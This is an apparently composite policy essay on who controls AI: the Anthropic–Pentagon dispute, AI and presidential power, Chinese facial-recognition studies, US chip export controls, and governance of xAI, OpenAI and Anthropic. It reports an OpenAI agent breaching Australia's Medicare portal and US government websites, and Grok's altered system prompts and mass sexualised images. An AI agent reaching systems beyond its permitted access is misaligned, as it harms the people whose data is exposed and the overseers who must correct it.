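Hegseth overstated Anthropic's power when he accused it of seeking a veto. He said the Department had many other suppliers, and it gave itself about six months to switch. A supplier the Department can replace in six months can cause delay and expense, but it can't prevent an operation for long. The government's argument would be much stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, because a few companies would then be making defence policy together.

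Anthropic's side of the argument starts from a company's ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. A developer also knows much about where its model fails, and the public benefits if it can discuss those failures without risking its other business. The Department could have protected its authority over military decisions by ending the contract. The wider penalties added little to that protection and served as a warning to other companies not to argue in public.

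The public can remove an official like Hegseth more easily than an executive like Amodei. The president can dismiss Hegseth at any time. Voters can replace the president or the president's party every four years, and Congress can remove a president by impeachment, though conviction takes two thirds of the Senate. Anthropic's board can dismiss Amodei and its customers can leave, but the public has no vote in either decision. People outside the United States cannot remove either man, and Anthropic's surveillance limit protects only Americans.

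But elections give voters little control over a particular use of AI, because they can't vote on a single contract clause or punish surveillance that stays secret. The courts acted faster in this dispute, with Lin suspending the penalties within a month. Congress did less. The 2010 law requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the Department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation, and the California court noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

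The government's lawyer also would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

### Presidential power without human limits

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that AI could weaken the checks on an elected president. He says the main limit on presidential power has always been practical, because one person can't direct nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an order, misinterpret it or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman joked that nothing would happen when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders as president.

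Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could remove such limits:

- Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify emergency powers that never end.
- Agencies could enforce every rule against everyone.
- The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each person.
- Military AI could act too fast, and in too much secrecy, for Congress to oversee it.
- A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every official's work against the president's wishes.

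The second of these can change what a law does without any change in its text. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically begins a case against each one. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to pursue only serious cases. If the fine is $1,000 and officials catch one offence in a hundred, offenders pay an average of $10 per offence. If AI catches every offence, the average rises to $1,000 without a new vote in Congress.

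Anthropic's limits cannot stop an agency from using an open model for the surveillance that Anthropic will not support. In a small precedent for monitoring officials, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's open model Llama 2 in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new conditions or resign, and Meta had no way to refuse.

Using AI to sort emails is still far from using it to run agencies, and Rozenshtein's argument is a forecast. But he identifies a weakness in relying on elections alone. Between elections, much of the resistance to an unlawful order comes from officials who refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. If a president needs fewer officials, fewer people can resist in these ways, and the danger is greatest in the armed forces. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that a government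 can control data centres and model weights more easily than the skills of millions of people, which gives the executive a natural advantage.

The bureaucratic resistance that delays an unlawful order can also delay a lawful policy that people voted for. And capable public administration could be one of AI's largest benefits. Rozenshtein himself expects faster services, better compliance with the law and less bias. An agency could correctly decide a disability claim in a day instead of making someone wait six months for payment. Tax authorities could find evasion that they lack the staff to investigate.

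The penalties against Anthropic held back some of that benefit. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access to Claude, although the dispute did not involve veterans' services. Rozenshtein does not measure the benefits, so they cannot be compared numerically with the dangers. But most of the benefits do not require the powers he fears. An agency can process disability claims faster without building a file on the whole population or training a model of the president's opinions.

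Congress could write that distinction into law. Rozenshtein suggests requiring congressional approval before the executive uses highly capable AI systems, and creating an independent inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to secret programmes. He doubts that either will happen soon, because a president can veto limits on presidential power and an override needs two thirds of both houses.

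A contract is easier to obtain than a statute, but it binds the government only when it uses that supplier's model. A statute could require any agency to get a warrant before analysing the location records of people it did not already suspect. It would apply whether the agency used Claude, a rival's model or a downloaded one, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude such analysis without a warrant.

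## Facial recognition in China and the sale of AI to authoritarian governments

A warrant requirement protects people only if a court can enforce it against the government. In China the Communist Party controls the courts and faces no competitive elections, so nobody outside the Party can overrule the police if they want to watch everyone. China is also a leading producer of facial recognition. Its local governments have bought a lot of it and recorded the purchases, so economists can study what the police gained from it.

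*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress unrest, and whether the state's purchases improve the technology. The study uses news database records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and Ministry of Finance records of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with companies that make facial recognition. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

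### From unrest to purchases

When unrest rose in a prefecture, usually a city and the area around it, the police there bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. An increase of about 18 events (one standard deviation) was followed by an increase of roughly 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

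This pattern alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for equipment. The economists therefore used the weather to test whether it did. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain help determine whether anyone protests in a particular city. Apart from the effect on protests, the police have no obvious reason to order facial recognition months after a thunderstorm. If purchases rise after unrest that can be predicted from the weather, the unrest probably caused the increase.

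An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. When the economists used these predictors to estimate the effect of unrest on purchases, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for local income and government revenue, which they did because bad weather might also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy. Local weather alone, not combined with unrest elsewhere in China, did not predict purchases.

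### From purchases to less unrest

Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different cities when the weather favoured protest. Comparing total unrest would be misleading, because the police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble. If such weather adds 8 incidents in an average city, their estimates imply that it adds about 6 where the police own one standard deviation more facial recognition. It adds about 3 where the police had built up much more of both facial recognition and cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect.

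Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, did not measurably reduce unrest. That counts against the idea that well-run cities both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

This half of the study is weaker than the first. The amount of facial recognition a city owns isn't close to random, as the weather is, and a police force that bought it may have become harsher in other ways at the same time. The economists checked police hiring and local leaders' career ambitions, and neither explained the result. The main estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly half.

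Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition technology, and more of the recruits took desk jobs. Rozenshtein worried that AI would let a president govern with fewer officials who might refuse an order. A police force that needs fewer officers on the street also depends less on their willingness to confront a crowd.

A reduction in unrest can benefit the officials who control the AI but harm residents. Many of the recorded events were demands for things like material aid or a change of policy, and people who cannot vote their rulers out have few other ways to make such demands.

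### How repression and innovation can support each other

A police contract brings a company money and often data, such as video from street cameras. The company trains its software on the data and can use what it learns in products for shops or offices, because the same data can serve more than one purpose. The better software then makes the next police system more effective. The state's demand for political control can therefore support technical progress that strengthens its control.

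The study's results fit this account. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies generally gained less if their first contract came from an agency other than the police in a place with as much unrest. A police contract also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, though few companies exported. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

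Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They counted registered products and upgrades, which they describe as mostly small inventions. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so their data would not show the loss if police money drew engineers away from medical imaging or drug design.

The contract data also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so they cover systems that match faces but not systems that can read and summarise a population's messages. The mechanism could be stronger with newer systems, which have more uses for the police and for business, but these data cannot show whether it is.

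### Whether central control stifles discovery

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects political control to slow innovation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, because no planner can know in advance what will work. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but its planned electronics centre at Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley, where people could experiment more freely.

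Frey thinks China is now moving in the Soviet direction. Officials increasingly steer licences, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates, and they chase crude targets such as patent counts, which encourages worthless filings. In his view, the most innovative companies, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections, and the law gives them little protection if officials turn against them.

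Frey and *AI-tocracy* may both be right, but about different kinds of work. The police know they want facial recognition that identifies more people, in worse light, at lower cost, and a state can pay for steady progress towards a goal like that. Frey is mainly concerned with discoveries that nobody knows to ask for.

His complaint about patent counts raises a doubt about the study by Beraja and colleagues, which counts software registrations, since companies might pad those too. Beraja and colleagues partly address this by showing that their results held when they counted only new products and major upgrades, and that companies with more registered software had higher market values. They also report that Chinese companies took the top four places in a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy.

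The evidence from Chinese language models is inconclusive. Several Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Frey's view. But one of them is DeepSeek, which Frey uses as an example of a company that succeeded without political favour. Distillation from American models may also explain some of the progress.

Researchers could get better evidence by following companies like DeepSeek as the state takes a closer interest in them. If Frey is right, their work should become more cautious and incremental, even if they release more products. If the mechanism in *AI-tocracy* extends beyond facial recognition, state contracts should help them produce methods that developers elsewhere copy. Researchers could also check whether cities that spent heavily on police AI later had fewer new companies in unrelated fields, a harm that the original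 study could not measure.

Whether an authoritarian state can produce AI breakthroughs matters less to the people it surveils. A state that cannot produce them can still copy or import them, and incremental improvements are enough to make facial recognition more effective.

### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

The same economists also studied exports of the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The economists then divided the 100 largest economies by how democratic they were.

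| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much overall, partly because they are richer. To test whether China favoured less democratic buyers, the economists controlled for income and distance and compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. On this comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. Chinese aid did not explain the difference, and American exports showed no clear bias toward either group.

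Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home, much as Chinese police forces bought more after local protests. Elections in these countries became less free and fair around the same time, while strong democracies that imported much the same systems had no such decline. The technology may not have caused the decline, since a ruler who is cracking down may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of one plan.

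The data include only announced deals. American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to publicise sales to autocracies, though some do, and one press release in the study concerns a sale to Kuwait. The economists found similar results when they left American sales out of the comparison between China and other exporters.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) argue for careful regulation of this trade because facial recognition can also benefit consumers and businesses. In China, police purchases of the technology reduced unrest and hospital purchases did not, so an exporting country could allow sales to hospitals and refuse sales to security agencies. But a government can order its hospitals to hand equipment or data to the police. The rule would also do little unless China adopted it.

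### American controls on chips

The United States has put most of its effort into controlling AI chips rather than surveillance software. Chips are easier to control because few companies can make advanced ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. According to Frey, Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised processors used to train large language models in 2025.

US export policy has changed several times. The Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.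 ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in January allowing case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and similar chips.

The next large change came on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips had been legally renting them in other countries. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing to companies with a headquarters or parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms.

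| Transaction | Position in December 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Selling H200-class chips to China | BIS reviews each application | Approved customers; 25% of proceeds to the US government; security and supply requirements |
| Renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese-owned companies | Licence required above a size threshold | Existing providers must get a licence by February 17, 2027 or face future restrictions |
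| Selling advanced chips to the Gulf monarchies | Licence required | BIS can attach security and reporting terms |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence newly required | Exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers, if the exporter reports the sale |

The rental threshold is 12 million on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can still rent roughly 760 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings.

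Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their neighbours are on an American list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the November rule restored the licence requirement for countries on that list. The United States has still been willing to sell to them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

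The United States decides which governments can buy AI chips by considering whether a government is a rival and whether the chips might end up with one. It does not require that citizens be able to remove their government, since it allows sales to Gulf monarchies that are no more democratic than China. Its criteria are reasonable for American security, but they don't protect Saudi dissidents, because a condition that keeps Chinese engineers out of a data centre in Riyadh does not stop the Saudi police from using it.

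The arrangement for China also gives the US government a financial interest in approving sales whose security risk its own officials must judge. If Nvidia sells $10 billion of H200s there, the government receives $2.5 billion, but it receives nothing if BIS refuses the licences.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen before. BIS must now enforce a complicated rule it did not write.

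### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) sets the two statements side by side and reports that some chips reached China through Southeast Asia. That route explains why BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours to the licence list.

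The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the smuggling would still be a large gap in the export controls.

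Nvidia announced new safeguards three days before Huang's testimony. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that companies renting out Nvidia's chips will have to use a tool that verifies their users' identities and locations. A location check could expose a server moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen. It would be less useful against a Chinese company that used a front company with real staff in Singapore. Nvidia earns money on chips that smugglers buy, so a regulator or independent auditor should test whether the tool works.

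### Whether denial protects people

Chip controls are a poor way to stop facial recognition. The police in Beraja and colleagues' data bought their systems before the 2022 controls began, and matching faces takes little computing power. Software commonly stores a face as a list of 512 numbers, which takes up about two kilobytes. The lists for all 30 million people in the Heilongjiang contract would take up about 61 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. Analysing video from thousands of cameras requires more machines, but they don't have to be the newest.

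A government can also protect its police from a shortage of computing. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and its police use 10. If export controls halve the supply and the police keep their 10, everyone else's share falls from 90 to 40. Hospitals, universities and small businesses bear the whole loss, and the surveillance continues. A shortage might do more to limit a system that used a large language model to read every citizen's messages, because that would need far more computing.

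The case for the controls is stronger if their purpose is to slow the development of frontier models with military uses. Training such models takes huge numbers of chips, so even controls that some buyers evade can make it slower and more expensive. Because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, the controls could also delay the release of ones that help criminals break into computer networks. But the delay would also affect people around the world who use those models for harmless purposes.

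The American chip restrictions also hurt countries they are not aimed at. Brazil is a democracy, but a Brazilian company now needs an American licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in São Paulo may be able to buy without one. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, though some of that is the Chinese business the rule was meant to stop.

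The rental rule also trades off access against oversight. The operator of a data centre in Singapore can check a customer's identity, notice an unusually large training run and cut the customer off, whereas an American supplier can do little about a chip that is already in Shenzhen. Selling H200s to China therefore gives up more control than renting them out abroad, just as publishing a model's weights gives up more control than selling access to it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the rule by moving training to China, where outsiders can see less of it. BIS could avoid some of this by licensing rentals to customers who accept monitoring.

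Export controls also strengthen the motive to build substitutes. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, written for investors, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls may help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers more than subsidies have. A subsidy makes a Chinese chip cheaper, but engineers may still prefer Nvidia's because their software already runs on it. Engineers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's, and the faults they report help Huawei improve. China would probably have wanted its own chips anyway, so the controls may have sped up their development rather than caused it.

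The case for export controls depends partly on when the most dangerous uses of AI arrive. If they are likely to arrive within two or three years, delaying Chinese developers may be worthwhile even though it leads to a stronger competitor later. If they are ten years away, the controls could use up American influence before it is most needed. Selling H200s instead gives Chinese developers more computing power now but keeps them dependent on Nvidia.

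Demand from the Chinese state helped build a facial recognition industry that then sold surveillance systems abroad, including a "safe city" project that Huawei supplied to Laos in 2015. The same could happen with AI chips if export controls create a similar home market for Huawei's chips and they become good enough to export. A government that cannot get an American licence could then buy its chips and its surveillance system from the same company, and the United States would have no say over either.

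## Who can overrule the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

A government can limit which AI systems a company sells and to whom, but the company's leaders decide how those systems behave from day to day. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors has the best chance of overruling the leaders from inside the company. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic give the power to choose directors to very different people.

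| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Elon Musk, through his votes in SpaceX, the parent company | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who holds the shareholder votes | Musk holds a large majority | Investors and staff own most shares, but cannot elect directors | The seven founders hold 50.1% |
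| Who can dismiss the chief executive | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | The board, which the foundation can replace | The board, most of which the trust can replace |
| Main test so far | The Grok scandals of 2025 and 2026 | The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 | No public attempt to dismiss Dario Amodei |

### A dominant owner at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, the rocket company he leads, in February 2026. Filings over several years have put his share of SpaceX's votes at around four fifths. That is enough to replace the directors, so the board would need his support to dismiss him. xAI began as a benefit corporation, whose directors must legally weigh the public good as well as profit, but it dropped that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year.

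xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and can change at any time. In February 2025 users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed another unauthorised change, and promised to publish its prompts and to stop staff from altering them without review.

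If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else reviewing the change first. Musk also changed Grok's politics on purpose. On July 10, 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok instead named low birth rates, one of Musk's worries.

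For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. By July 11, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk could therefore steer Grok's politics but not set them exactly.

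That same week, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. Within days, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's.

The largest scandal began at the end of December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in that time, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not see the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

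X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general each opened an investigation. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February.

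Outside pressure changed Grok within about two weeks, which is fast for regulation but slow given that Grok was generating 190 images a minute. Government blocks worked quickly because a government can impose one without first proving its case, but they also cut off everyone who was using Grok harmlessly. A board with the power to dismiss the chief executive could have demanded a narrower fix on the first day.

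### How far a chatbot can move voters

Control of a chatbot's instructions could be worth a lot to someone with political aims. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot they had instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Trump. They report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point effect was about four times what earlier studies found for political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

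The chatbots persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were false. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

These figures don't translate directly into votes. A shift of a few points on a scale of support will change the vote only of people who were nearly undecided. The participants had also agreed to talk about politics, unlike someone who asks Grok for a recipe. But the experiment tested only a single conversation, and people may use the same chatbot every day for years.

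Small effects can still matter in a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020. If a million Georgia voters had used a slanted chatbot, and it had moved one in 100 of them from Biden to Trump, the margin would have shifted by 20,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. The one-in-100 figure is invented. Competition would probably limit such a slant, because users who notice it can switch to another chatbot, but they are less likely to notice when a chatbot slants its answers by leaving things out.

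### A foundation over a company at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and had the legal right to do so. The directors controlled a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and four days after the dismissal Altman was set to return. Many of those employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. All but one of the directors who had served with Altman soon left the board.

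People still disagree about why the directors dismissed Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, cites an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. On either account, the board could dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the company running without him. Legal power over an AI company has little effect if the people who can build its models will follow the chief executive to a rival.

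When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not the interests of shareholders. A foundation committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

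These powers are stronger than those of most companies' overseers, but the people who hold them are not very independent of the business. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can observe the company's board but has no vote on it.

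Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule a decision already made. OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop a release themselves, as they did on September 28, 2026, when the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but the committee's power matters most when Altman wants to go ahead.

The attorneys general could enforce the conditions, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political clout to do it well. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

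Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued on the ground that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Musk could at least argue that he was a wronged donor, but most of the people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit have no standing to sue over it.

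### A trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, it also gave power to its seven founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, which the founders hold jointly, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

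The founders keep that majority however many shares Anthropic sells, and even if they give away nearly all their own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they could lose it. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The majority disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

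In principle, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei. In late October they would have struggled to do so. The board then had six members and one vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Fried and Reiter's list from April shows that the trust had chosen three of those six, one short of a majority: Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. The trust could have filled the vacancy or replaced a director, so its control depends on whether the trustees are willing to act in a crisis.

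Even then, the trust doesn't fully control one of its four board seats. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so she has a part in limiting the trust that is meant to check her and her brother.

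A large enough majority of shareholders has also been able to change the trust's terms, or get rid of it altogether, without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but they did not say how large it was. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

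*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on the company's charter before the listing, found that the trust's rights in the charter had one protection, since changing them also needed the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so the trust's appointees could block the change. But a separate trust agreement, which was not public, might have offered another way to change those rights.

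The founders' new share makes a revolt by outside investors much less likely. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the general votes, so if the rule for changing the trust counts those votes, no large majority can form without the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but offers much less protection against bad decisions by the founders.

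Fried and Reiter are more worried about trustees with too much power than about trustees with too little. They call people in this position "agents without principals" because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters or investors. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Their decision led to a long fight that cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars in market value. During that fight, Unilever also gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to keep selling the ice cream there, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

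Two failures, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, are too few to establish a rule. Unlike an ice cream company, an AI company could make a wrong decision that harms people who never buy its product, which is a good reason to accept some risk to investors. Fried and Reiter's argument about competition is harder to answer. If a trust stops one company from releasing a dangerous model and a rival without a trust releases a similar one, the public gains little.

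In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause work on potentially dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so their main remedy for such a decision is to replace directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen no rule requiring the board to approve the release of a powerful model.

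### Careless controllers

A company can do harm without anyone in it wanting to. A controller who doesn't check what a system is doing, or who learns of an accident and says little about it, is unsafe even with good intentions. Replacing a malicious leader with a benevolent one doesn't help if the new leader also skips the checks.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model carrying out a task on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that left out the Medicare breach. Its agents had also gained access to websites of two US government bodies, and OpenAI didn't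 notice until outside researchers found out.

The Australian prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay in telling officials would have been dangerous in a more serious case, because they cannot warn patients or close a gap they don't know about. OpenAI apologised, and Australia began planning tougher rules.

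California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16, but over a different incident, the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A New York Times report cited by Görgen gives the claim some support. It says employees had warned managers months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, and managers reportedly answered that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

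Lawsuits like this matter because they give companies a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose better monitoring costs a company $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%, and a breach would do $200 million of harm to outsiders. The monitoring prevents $16 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But if half of such harm is never discovered or never reaches a court, the company saves only $8 million in expected damages and is better off without the monitoring. Late reporting weakens the incentive further, because a company that can conceal accidents has less reason to prevent them.

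A lawsuit is still a slow check. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. The case also depends on a state with the money and legal authority to pursue a company based there. Australia had much less power over OpenAI, although the breach exposed an Australian system. None of this removed anyone at the top, and Altman was still chief executive when California sued. OpenAI's foundation could have dismissed him at any time, but its directors would have had to consider that when the board fired him in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

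### The White House commitment

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Musk signed for xAI. The accord is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to assess the controls, and have a board committee review the results. Görgen adds that each company should name a team to prevent unintended intrusions.

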